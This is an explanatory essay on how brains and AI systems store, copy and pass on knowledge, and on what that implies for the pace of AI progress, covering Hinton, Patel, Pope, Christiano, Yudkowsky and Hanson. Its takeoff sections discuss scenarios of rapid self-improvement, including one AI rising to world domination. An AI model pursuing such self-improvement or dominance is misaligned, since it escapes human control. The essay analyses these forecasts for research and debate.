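# How Knowledge Is Stored, Copied and Passed On in Brains and in AI, and What This Implies for the Pace of AI Progress

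## What it means to store, copy and pass on knowledge

People learn most of what they know from others, through speech, writing, demonstration and supervised practice. This transfer is slow and loses much of the knowledge, and whatever a person has not passed on disappears when they die. Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other current AI systems, store what they have learned as a long list of numbers in a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. Researchers disagree about what this difference implies for the pace of AI progress. Comparing brains and machines requires a common unit, and engineers who worked on telegraphs and telephones developed one, the bit.

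### The bit and entropy

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) introduces the idea with the game Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of a thing and the other asks yes/no questions to identify it. Each well-chosen question halves the number of remaining candidates. One question can therefore distinguish between two candidates, two questions between four, and twenty between 2^20, a little over a million. Picking one item from a million equally likely items thus takes about 20 bits.

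The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory, Shannon (1948) defended using a logarithm partly because it matches intuition. Two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, and on a logarithmic scale they do, even though two cards have the square of the number of possible states that one has.

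Real messages are rarely all equally likely. For these Shannon defined the *entropy* of a source, the average information per message:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible message and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose a weather station sends one of four reports: sun with probability 1/2, cloud with 1/4, rain with 1/8 and snow with 1/8. Then

H = (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits.

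The result here is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to learn the report. Someone who asks "Is it sun?", then if necessary "Is it cloud?", then "Is it rain?", will need 1.75 questions on average. If the four reports were equally likely, the average would be two. A desert station that always reports sun has an entropy of zero, because no questions are needed.

English text is much more predictable than a choice among four equally likely reports, because a reader can guess much of what comes next. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely and came in random order, each would carry about 4.75 bits. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50 percent redundant, counting only regularities that span up to about eight letters. One way he checked this was to delete letters from a passage and have a person restore them. Zheng and Meister use a later estimate that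 puts the information lower, at about one bit per character. By that estimate, treating a typist's keystrokes as random overstates the information in them about fivefold.

### Size, rate, novelty and use

Arguments about brains and AI tend to slide between several quantities that all go by the name of information.

The size of a store is the maximum number of bits it could hold. A switch with two stable positions holds one bit, and N such switches hold N bits. A store can also be nearly empty. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's connections have room for thousands of times more information than a person could ever take in.

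The rate of a channel is the number of bits it carries per second. Shannon's example is a teletype with 32 symbols. Each symbol represents five bits, so a machine that sends n symbols per second has a capacity of 5n bits per second. Capacity is again a maximum, and the actual rate depends on what the source sends.

How much *new* information a message brings also depends on the receiver. Formally, it is the uncertainty about the message that remains given everything the receiver already knows. Shannon showed that prior knowledge can never raise this uncertainty on average, and it is zero if the receiver could have predicted the whole message. A cable that carries the same file all day at full speed delivers nothing new after the first transmission. This matters for AI because many copies of one model can run at once. A thousand identical copies that read the same book in the same way learn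 no more between them than one would.

Shannon deliberately left usefulness out of his measure of information, writing that the meaning of messages is "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, warns that a meaningful message and pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information. The order of a shuffled pack of cards takes about 226 bits to specify. At one bit per character, that is as much as an English sentence of two or three lines, which might explain how to tell an edible mushroom from a deadly one. No formula converts bits into usefulness, so the ratio between human and machine transmission rates, however large, is not the ratio of their progress.

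### Knowledge in a brain and knowledge in a file

Neuroscientists generally think the brain stores memories in the strengths of its synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell influences another, and to some extent in the properties of individual cells. Genes provide a plan for the brain that is much the same in everyone. Experience then adjusts the strengths of each person's synapses over their lifetime.

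The knowledge in a brain is hard to copy, partly because no instrument can read every synapse in a living brain. The deeper problem is that a complete list of synapse strengths would be of little use to anyone else, since each strength has its effect only among the particular cells it connects, and no two brains have the same cells in the same arrangement. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal, because the knowledge is lost when the hardware stops working. Such computation can run on very little power because it exploits the quirks of one piece of hardware.

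In an artificial network, the counterparts of synaptic strengths are the *weights*, or parameters, which are adjustable numbers that together hold what the network has learned. A language model receives text as a series of *tokens*, each a word or piece of a word. The program turns the tokens into numbers, combines these with the weights through a long sequence of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The same model can run on physically different machines because this procedure does not depend on which machine does the arithmetic. Hinton notes that this independence requires high energy use and precise manufacture. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he adds that a network survives the total destruction of its hardware as long as someone has saved the weights.

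A *copy*, or instance, is one running process that uses a given set of weights. Unlike a human apprentice, each new copy starts with everything the original learned in training.

### How a model learns, and how it can teach

Developers train a language model by showing it text and having it predict each next token. At first the weights are random, so the predictions are useless. After each batch of text, the training program compares the predictions with the tokens that followed, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. One such adjustment of all the weights is called a *gradient update*, and training consists of a very large number of them.

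An update to a model is a list of numbers, one for each weight. A program can therefore average the updates that identical copies compute from different data, and apply the result to every copy. Brains can't combine what they learn this way, because the synapses in one brain don't correspond one-to-one with those in another.

*Distillation* transfers knowledge through a model's outputs rather than its weights. Developers run a trained network, the teacher, on many inputs and train a second network, the student, to reproduce its outputs. The two may differ in size and design, but the student can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal on the chosen inputs. Hinton describes how knowledge could pass between two mortal computers in the same way, with the younger mimicking the older's outputs. He likens this to education, which he calls slow and painful.

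A model can also learn without any change to its weights. The *context window* is the text it can read at once, including its instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. A user can paste in the rules of an unfamiliar game, and the model may then play by them. That learning disappears when the session ends, unless someone saves it as notes for a later session or as data for further training. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the start-up Noeri as saying that most AI today is "trained once and then frozen". Noeri sells a remedy for this, so it has an interest in describing the problem starkly, but the description is usually accurate for the weights themselves.

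### Culture as a way of accumulating knowledge

*Cumulative culture* is knowledge that grows over generations because each one inherits what the last one knew and adds to it. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay against the expectation of a sudden surge in AI ability, explains why this matters by comparing people with other animals. In Pope's simplified picture, everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation, whereas people pass on some of what they learn. Pope likens this to distillation, with the older generation supplying better training data for the younger. Many animals do learn from their parents by imitation, so the picture is too stark, but people are unusual in how far their inherited knowledge has kept growing.

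How far it can grow depends on *transmission fidelity*, the share of a skill or body of knowledge that survives being passed from one learner to the next. A toy calculation gives a feel for it. Let each generation retain a share f of what the last one knew and discover one unit of knowledge for itself. If f is zero, every generation ends with one unit. If f is 0.9, the stock climbs and levels off at 10 units, where losses cancel discoveries. At 0.99 it levels off at 100. A modest improvement in copying thus multiplies the eventual stock by ten, and with perfect copying there is no ceiling at all. (In reality discoveries also depend on how much people already know, which the calculation ignores.)

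Copying a file of weights exactly reproduces everything the weights hold, but copying alone does not make knowledge accumulate. A new model inherits knowledge from an old one only if its developers reuse the old model's weights or outputs, and Pope conceded in 2023 that developers were training each new system from scratch.

### Jumps in level and changes in rate

People can mean different things when they ask whether AI progress will "jump". AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of 38 historical trends in technology, defines a *discontinuity* as abrupt progress far above the earlier trend, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. For example, a measure that had been rising by two units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention now brings it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but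 took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In the study, a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate and anything above that as large.

Whether progress looks discontinuous depends heavily on the measure used. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of a short message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of trend. Yet when AI Impacts tracked telecommunications by the amount of data a line carries multiplied by the distance, it found no discontinuity of even ten years between 1840 and 2015. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts' companion page on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), excludes cases where a measure goes from zero to something, because every new product would otherwise count as an infinite jump.

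A one-time rise in level is different from a lasting rise in the rate of progress. If a capability doubles every year, a sudden gain worth three years of progress multiplies it by eight. It then doubles yearly as before and stays three years ahead of the old trend. If its doubling time instead falls to six months, there is no visible change that day, but the capability is three years ahead of the old trend after three years and ten years ahead after ten, and the gap keeps widening. Both kinds of change can happen together. After the printing press arrived in Western Europe, book production jumped and its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

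Shared weights could in principle help developers once, when they first combine what many copies have learned, or continually, if each round of combined learning makes the next more productive. Easy copying alone is weak evidence for a jump in AI progress. AI Impacts points out that all software is easy to copy, and that a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that was already running on many machines.

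The dispute is about whether copying weights and pooling what the copies learn will make AI progress faster than human transmission of knowledge ever allowed, and whether it will cause a sudden jump in that progress. Hinton holds that digital systems will outpace people because thousands of identical copies can study different data and average their weight changes. Pope holds that human progress surged because culture removed a barrier to passing knowledge between generations, and that AI training has no comparable barrier left to remove. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, holds that skill comes from practice, and that most of the data AI systems would need for practice will not exist until they work in the wider economy.

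## The view that AI copies pooling their learning will outpace people

Hinton came to his view while trying to make computers use less power. In his last couple of years at Google, which he left in 2023, he looked for a way to run large language models on analog hardware at about 30 watts, like a brain, instead of something like a megawatt. He never made it work, he recalls in Sana's podcast interview *Rethinking AI’s power and limits*. But the attempt made him appreciate digital machines, because digital copies of a network can exchange weights freely, which networks tied to the quirks of one analog chip cannot do. Hinton had always assumed that AI would become smarter by becoming more like the brain. He now decided that it already had something "much better than our brains", according to the interview transcript in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*.

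### How copies pool their learning

In Hinton's scheme, many copies of a model read different data, exchange their gradient updates and each apply the average. All of them then hold the same weights again, and the cycle repeats. If N copies start from weights w, and Δᵢ is the change that copy i works out from its own data, the new weights are

w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

For example, a weight might be 0.50 in each of three copies of a model. Training on each copy's own data would change the weight by +0.03 in the first, −0.01 in the second and +0.04 in the third. The average change is +0.02, so the weight becomes 0.52 in all three. Every other weight is updated in the same way.

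Hinton sometimes speaks of averaging weights and sometimes of averaging weight changes. The two give the same result for copies that start out identical. In the example, the copies would have reached 0.53, 0.49 and 0.54 on their own, which also average 0.52. If each copy has read the same amount and made only one update, the average also matches what a single copy would have reached by reading all the data and then making one update. Developers rely on this match with a single copy when they spread a training run over thousands of chips, a practice known as data parallelism. The match is exact only for a single step, which is why Hinton has the copies do "a tiny bit of learning" before they share again. Copies that have learned separately for months are harder to combine.

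*Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, a listener's write-up of one of Hinton's lectures, gives an example of the gain over human learning. Ten thousand copies of an AI each take a different course and average what they learn, so every copy then knows all the courses. Ten thousand students would each have to take every course to get the same result, which comes to 100 million enrolments instead of 10,000.

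The listener's notes also claim that this makes the knowledge of language models grow faster than the computing power spent on them. That doesn't follow, because 10,000 copies taking 10,000 courses use 10,000 times as much computation as one copy taking one course. Pooling saves time but no computation compared with a single machine that reads everything in sequence, though it saves a great deal of both compared with people, who must each learn everything afresh.

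### Hinton's figures

Hinton has put numbers on this advantage several times, and they measure different things. In his 2023 abstract, he wrote that sharing weight changes is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person, but he gave no figure for bits. In the abstract for his University of Bristol lecture in June 2025, he called digital copies "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". He also softened the causal claim, describing sharing as only "one reason" that chatbots know so much.

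The trillion figure comes from a mid-2026 interview on the Big Technology Podcast. According to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" each time they average their changes. The figure for people, about 100 bits per sentence, comes from the undated lecture notes.

At 100 bits per sentence, a trillion-bit exchange between copies carries as many bits as ten billion sentences. A person who spoke a sentence every five seconds without sleeping would need about 1,600 years to say them. This ratio is up to ten thousand times larger than the "millions" in the Bristol abstract. Neither number is a measurement. The trillion comes from counting one bit for each connection, and it doesn't establish whether copies that exchange a trillion bits also learn a trillion bits.

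Hinton claims in the Bristol abstract that AI copies share information millions of times more efficiently than people, and that they know thousands of times more. If both claims are right, most of the advantage in sharing has not turned into knowledge. Pooling gave developers speed, but a chatbot's broad knowledge doesn't strictly require it. A single machine could in principle learn as much by reading the same text in sequence, though this would take thousands of times longer, which is too slow to be practical for a company.

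The second part of Hinton's case does not depend on copies. In a 2023 television interview with Scott Pelley (extract at Digital Scholarship), he observed that the largest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots held far more knowledge. He inferred that they have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections. Pooling can explain how a model gets through so much text, but not why fewer connections should hold more. Hinton's proposed explanation is backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradient updates. In his 2023 abstract, he states that it scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. He told Sana that he has been asking for some 30 years whether the brain does something similar.

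### Learning more than people already know

Averaging shares what one copy has learned with the others, but people wrote most of the text that language models are trained on. Copies that pooled only what they learned from this text might learn everything people have written down and nothing more. Hinton has two answers to this objection.

In an old experiment, Hinton trained a network on images of handwritten digits after giving half of them the wrong label. He kept each wrong label fixed, so the network could not correct it by seeing the same image again with the right one. The network still made errors on 5 percent of images or fewer. If the wrong labels are spread at random over the other nine digits, then among images of a given digit, half have the right label and only about one in 18 has any particular wrong one. The network can therefore recover the pattern from many unreliable examples.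 Hinton compares it to a student who dismisses half of what an advisor says and ends up smarter than the advisor. The result shows that a learner can be more accurate than its teachers when their mistakes are scattered, but if all the teachers make the same mistake, more copies reading more text will learn it too.

Hinton's other answer is that AI can learn by practising. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first imitated human games and then played against itself, using calculation to check and improve its first impressions. It later made a move that experts took for a blunder and then recognised as brilliant. Hinton expects language models to train their intuitions in the same way, by reasoning to a conclusion and then correcting the first guess that conflicts with it. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaGo could generate as much practice as its computers allowed. A salesperson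 or a nurse cannot practise like that, and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had this kind of work in mind when he took up the argument.

### Firms staffed by copies

In early 2025 Patel published the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It describes companies in which every worker and manager is an AI that can do almost anything a person can. Patel thinks people who expect such systems focus too much on how clever each one will be and too little on what they could do collectively because they are digital.

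Patel argues that a firm that has trained one outstanding AI engineer can run a million copies of it, each with the original's judgment and unwritten know-how. Because the training cost is spread over all the copies, the firm can afford to spend far more on educating that engineer than it would on a human employee. It can also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Patel even imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace the company's 30,000 middle managers and review every piece of code.

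A central "mega-Sundar" would send out smaller, specialised versions of itself, made by distillation, and absorb what they learned from customers and engineers. Patel calls this merging. He expects it to remove what he sees as the great handicap of human social learning, which is that nobody can copy knowledge from one brain to another. Companies today spend years teaching people what they need to know for a job. Following the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, he attributes much of a society's inventiveness to how many minds it connects and how freely ideas move between them. An AI firm would have far more minds than any company today and, Patel claims, could transfer knowledge between them perfectly.

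Successful AI firms could also copy themselves. Patel takes this point from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answered that people aren't interchangeable and a company can't duplicate them. A firm made of software could copy its staff and methods exactly, and the market would then select among the variants.

Patel's version of merging is broader than Hinton's. He says it need not be a "naive process of gradient updating and averaging". The copies might write summaries, pass on the internal numbers that a network computes between input and output, or have specific facts edited into their weights. In his present-day example, Tesla's driving software, the cars send in driving records and the company trains one model on them, so no separately trained copies are merged. Pooling the data and retraining achieves much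 of what pooling weights would, but the learning happens centrally and later.

The claim of perfect transfer is the weakest part of the essay. Patel himself notes that a firm might prefer its AIs to communicate in tokens, because squeezing a thought into a few words forces the sender to work out what matters. If so, the limited bandwidth between people has some value, and more bandwidth would not bring a proportional benefit. He also concedes that a huge firm would still need profits and losses to judge whether its plans were good, and copies cannot get that information from each other. He gave himself a 25 percent chance of being roughly right about how such firms would work, assuming that AIs with the full range of human abilities exist.

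### Learning on the job

A few months later, in a June 2025 piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that people are useful at work less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice, and that language models did not do these things. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to edit transcripts and choose clips for his show, and rated the results five out of ten. A model could pick up his preferences after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it lost them by the end of the session.

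Patel compares teaching a model to a saxophone lesson in which the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong for the next student to read. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become, but instructions were the only way users could teach a model. This complaint also counts against one of the ways of merging what copies learn in his earlier essay. He reports that a coding assistant would often undo a hard-won improvement because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it. If a summary loses that much between one half-hour and the next, summaries passed between a million copies would lose at least as much.

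Patel thinks *continual learning*, lasting improvement from experience after deployment, would let AI copies learn on the job throughout the economy and combine what they learned. One AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Such a system might become a superintelligence "quite rapidly", even without further progress in algorithms. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in contrast to the more familiar scenario in which AI systems inside a laboratory design ever better successors.

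In the essay, Patel predicts a "huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once continual learning works. But he expects plenty of warning, because competition will push companies to release an early, faulty version first. He put even odds on AI being able, by 2032, to learn white-collar work as easily as a person does.

### The argument as a chain of premises

Put together, the case that Hinton and Patel make runs as follows.

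1. Developers can copy a trained model exactly and run many copies at once. This is true today.
2. Copies that start from the same weights can learn from different data and average their weight changes, so that each gains from what all of them read. This is true today of training, where the copies share their changes after every small step.
3. One such exchange moves far more bits than speech or writing can. This is true as a count of the bits sent. How much knowledge those bits carry is open.
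4. Copies at work in the economy will learn from their experience as well as human employees do. In June 2025 Patel judged that no system could do this, and saw no obvious way to add it to existing models.
5. Developers will be able to merge what copies have learned in very different jobs without losing much of it. This depends on methods that nobody has yet shown to work on that scale.
6. AI systems that pool their working experience will therefore improve faster than people, who have to teach one another. This is a prediction, and it stands or falls with the two premises before it.

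Hinton has compared AI copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. His public statements often blur the difference between training models and using them, and a physicist objects to this in "Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?" (*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*), an article in the South Korean online newspaper OhmyNews. The physicist replies that current language models do nearly all their learning before release, and that what they pick up in a conversation never reaches the weights by itself. Someone has to select useful data from conversations, pay for the computation to train new weights, and send those weights to every server.

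This objection is correct about chatbots in use, and it means that Hinton's strongest evidence applies to training. Two of the physicist's other points are weaker. Copies are not exactly identical, because different machines round their arithmetic differently, but they don't need to be, since each exchange gives them all the same weights again. One server's data may also raise a weight that another's would lower, but this happens constantly in ordinary training, where the conflicting changes are averaged and the model still learns.

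Two replies to Patel's essay mainly disputed how soon copies might learn at work. In one, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, put even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did. He described a crude way to get there, in which developers would retrain their models every week, and eventually every day, on data that increasingly came from real work. This would pool learning as Tesla does, without requiring a new way for a single copy to learn.

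The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether continual learning would lead rapidly to superintelligence. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ before long, equal to about 3,300 lifetimes. If a model could learn as much from each experience as the most capable people do, using no more computation than the brain, developers would have enough computing power to make it vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt concluded that when such learning arrives, it will either be less efficient than a person's or need much more computation per experience. In the latter case, Patel's explosion might not be so rapid.

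Both also expected AI to automate most or all AI research before it could learn on the job as well as people do. The *AI 2027* co-author based his earlier date on this, reasoning that automated researchers would find the missing methods sooner. If they are right, automated research will already have sped up AI progress by the time copies can pool what they learn at work.

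## The view that AI training already has what culture gave humans

Hinton and Patel compare AI copies with people, who have to teach one another slowly, while Pope compares AI with the evolution of the human species. His April 2023 essay argues against the *sharp left turn*, a prediction that an AI system will develop its own way of learning and improve much faster than gradient updates could improve it. Supporters of the prediction argue that something similar happened with humans. Evolution improved brains slowly for ages, and then human brains, which learn much faster than evolution does, built civilisation in an instant on evolution's timescale. Pope thinks human history doesn't support the prediction. His essay won first prize in the Open Philanthropy Worldviews contest, and the win prompted at least one full-length rebuttal, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence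 For the Sharp Left Turn*.

### How most learning used to be lost

In Pope's account, animals learned much faster than they evolved, but their learning died with them. Within each generation, animals learned in billions of small steps, while evolution took only one, as those that reproduced most passed on slightly more of their genes. Because only evolution carried anything into the next generation, brains could become better at learning for millions of years while little of what they learned accumulated.

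Culture could change this without any sudden improvement in the brain. Pope argues that ancestral brains had been improving smoothly all along, and that the leap came when what our ancestors learned could build up from one generation to the next.

The researcher Jan Kulveit and others objected that many animals also pass on what they learn. Pope answered in the comments that these animals already pass on as much as their means of transmission allow. A young animal that copies its parents gains about the same advantage they had, so the species' advantage over what its genes alone would give it stays constant. Among people, however, the amount passed on kept growing.

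### The calculation and its assumptions

To show how large the difference in speed could be, Pope supposes that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 updates per second × 31.5 million seconds per year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Genetic evolution makes one update per generation. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, culture still gains about 126,000 updates in the same time, which Pope rounds to a 100,000-fold advantage.

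Pope's inputs are all assumptions rather than measurements. He offers the figures of two updates a second and one part in 10,000 as cautious guesses. He also treats a generation of natural selection as a single update, equal in value to one update in a brain, and counts only one brain. Changing these assumptions changes the result greatly.

| Assumption | Speed of culture relative to genetic evolution |
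|---|---|
| Pope's figures | 126,000 |
| The brain learns only during 16 waking hours a day | 84,000 |
| One part in a million is passed on | 1,260 |
| One genetic update is worth 1,000 brain updates | 126 |
| One part in a million is passed on, and one genetic update is worth 1,000 brain updates | 1.3 |
| 100 brains each learn something different | 12.6 million |

Pope expects a brain update to be worth more than a genetic one because he thinks the brain probably has the better learning procedure. This would raise the ratio. But a genetic update reflects the survival and reproduction of a whole population, while a brain update may record something as minor as where someone left a spear. Counting more brains should raise the ratio only to the extent that they learn different things, and most people in a generation learn much the same things.

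Culture would lose its advantage only if the guesses overstated it by a combined factor of about 100,000, so it is fairly safe to say that culture was faster. The size of the advantage is very uncertain, which matters because Pope argues that AI development has no reserve of wasted learning as large as the one culture released. If the true ratio were 126 rather than 126,000, a comparable reserve in AI would be much easier to imagine.

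### Why Pope sees no such waste in AI development

To repeat the human leap by the same mechanism, an AI developer would have to let a system learn for billions of steps, make one small change to its design, delete everything it had learned and start again. Pope points out that no sensible developer would do this. Developers put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result. They use relatively little computation to search for good designs. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computation as the final run.

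Researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another, as evolution did. In one such method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, the inner process used 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer one. Other researchers later removed almost all of the inner computation and got about the same performance. Pope concludes that even a hundredfold imbalance between the two levels would be inefficient, let alone a billionfold one.

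Developers in 2023 trained each new model from scratch, which looks a lot like a generation dying and seems to weaken Pope's argument. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times more computation than the one before, so there is little to recover from the old ones. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11 percent of what the newest one used. Perfect reuse would therefore add about 11 percent to the newest model's effective training. If computation only doubled each time, perfect reuse would at most double the effective training.

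This is a good reply about training, but it leaves out the learning Patel wants to save, which models do in use and then lose, much as Pope's animals lose theirs. By Pope's measure, recovering that learning would still fall well short of the human leap. If a company used ten times as much computation to run a model as to train it, and all of that computation produced learning as efficiently as training does, the total would rise elevenfold. That would be a very large gain for an AI company, but thousands of times smaller than the 100,000-fold human leap. Patel could answer that computation is the wrong measure, because an hour at a real job may teach a model things that no amount of reading would.

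### Fast progress by other routes

Pope thinks AI progress could still become very fast in two ways. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out their own training data. His example is an AI that tries to get better at bioengineering by running a rapid cycle of gathering and analysing biological data, well ahead of human scientists.

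He admits that both resemble culture, since the output of one round feeds the learning of the next. But he expects a smaller relative jump from either, because neither would suddenly release a learning process several orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He added in the comments that the human leap depended on a jump of five to nine orders of magnitude in usable learning power, and he does not expect any developer to get that much more computation than its predecessors. He also thinks an AI can improve its training data only so far without running new experiments, just as scientific theory stalls without new observations. He expects the gains to be narrower as well. People became capable in many fields because science and other inquiry kept widening what they could learn from, so he does not expect an AI to suddenly become good at everything unless its training data widens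 too.

If culture sped things up 100,000-fold, a thousandfold acceleration of AI progress would be a hundred times smaller than the human leap, but it would still overturn existing plans for AI. The comparison also gives less reassurance about AI research than Pope seems to want. He observes that people never redesigned their own brains, so the human past contains no example of this kind of feedback. If so, we cannot use it to predict how abrupt the feedback would be. When one commenter suggested that a better algorithm or a new way of learning could give a single training run important new abilities, Pope agreed that jumps from such sources were more likely and denied only that evolution is evidence for them.

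Another commenter imagined meerkats that inherited everything their ancestors had known. They would probably live like ordinary meerkats, only perhaps 30 percent better at it. The limit on how much knowledge can accumulate therefore depends on the learner as well as on how knowledge is passed on, and the commenter doubted that this limit rose smoothly as human ancestors evolved. If it didn't, Pope's explanation of the human leap is incomplete. Hinton's copies could likewise exchange everything they know and still be unable to do much with it.

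### Christiano on chimpanzees

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion by another route in "Takeoff speeds", a 2018 essay. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Christiano expects a takeoff that is slow only by a special definition, under which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, roughly the present rate, doubling takes 23 years. Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed this definition in 2021.

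In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano bases this expectation on the premises that it is easier to build a worse version of something than a better one, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an impact. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, because they are close relatives of ours with broadly similar brains but have far less than a tenth of our technology.

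Christiano answers that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution selected them for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for being useful. An individual gains little by passing on knowledge that mostly benefits the group, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at building up culture may have been available for a long time without being selected. When conditions changed and selection began to favour those abilities, progress was rapid. AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more steadily. He notes that features of a technology that nobody is trying to improve often do change abruptly.

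Pope and Christiano attribute the human leap to different peculiarities of evolution. Pope argues that evolution had no way to keep what brains learned, while Christiano argues that there was little selection pressure for brains that could share what they learned. Christiano's explanation leaves more room for a jump in AI, because a jump could happen with any valuable ability that developers have neglected.

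Richard Ngo pressed this point in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. For years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, most AI researchers dismissed neural networks, which later took over the field. Ngo also doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. He gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, but only a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue all simple but powerful changes to AI. The second claim is stronger than Christiano needs, since developers could miss some improvements for a while and still make fairly steady progress. One reason, which Ngo himself mentions, is that an AI with large gaps in its abilities can still be valuable if people fill them, whereas an animal must do everything well enough to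 survive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a very fast takeoff, thinks Christiano explains away the evidence too quickly. He argues that, whatever evolution was selecting for, relatively few genetic changes turned something like a chimpanzee into a human. So there must be designs in which a small addition produces a very broad gain in ability, and AI developers might come across one. In his comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky also asks which company before Amazon had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached a tenth of Amazon's market value. He is right that near-misses can have almost no impact. But he concedes that the path should look somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability, and we can't infer from the existence of such designs how likely developers are to find one before lesser systems have changed the economy.

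### Hanson on shared content

Yudkowsky had already argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought one AI could improve itself from obscurity to world domination, possibly within weeks. Hanson distinguished an AI system's architecture, the few basic features that affect everything else, from its content, the many small parts and pieces of knowledge that developers can add or exchange separately. He replied that if AI advances mainly through more and better content, and developers share much of it through common standards, then one project cannot easily get far ahead of the rest.

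Hanson's favourite example is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build still better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet it never became radically more productive than everyone else, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argues that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He calculates that even twenty deep discoveries, each making an AI system twice as effective, would multiply its power only about a millionfold, which he considers nowhere near enough for a small project to take over the world.

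Hanson rules out a runaway leader, but his argument doesn't count against a general acceleration. He thinks the AI sector as a whole might grow very quickly, and he reads economic history as suggesting that within a century the world economy could shift, over several years, to growing a hundred or a thousand times faster than it does today.

Yudkowsky objected that AIs can't trade content so easily, because two systems of different design that each learn to recognise an apple store the concept in different internal formats. He said it is usually easier for a new system to learn the concept from examples than to copy it from another system. Hanson attributed this to academic habits. He argued that researchers want to publish novel designs, while commercial developers have good reasons to adopt standards and share.

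A commenter in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the debate, finds evidence for both sides. Developers mostly retrained their systems without reusing anything, which the commenter thinks would be very surprising if Hanson were right. But the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating human experts, which supports Hanson's belief that an AI must inherit much of what people already know. Developers did end up sharing a vast stock of content in the form of human writing, which any design of network can learn from.

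Weights are harder to share between rivals. Copies of one model can average what they learn, but differently built models from two companies cannot, and neither company has much reason to hand over what its copies learned from customers. Hanson lists information leaks among the factors that keep competitors close together. Among those that drive them apart, he lists cumulative advantage, where winning once makes it easier to win again. Experience pooled inside one company would leak less than published research does, and the company with the most copies at work would collect the most experience. If Patel's kind of learning on the job becomes possible, Hanson's argument for a close race will be weaker than it was when developers relied mainly on the same public text.

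## The view that new experience is the scarce input

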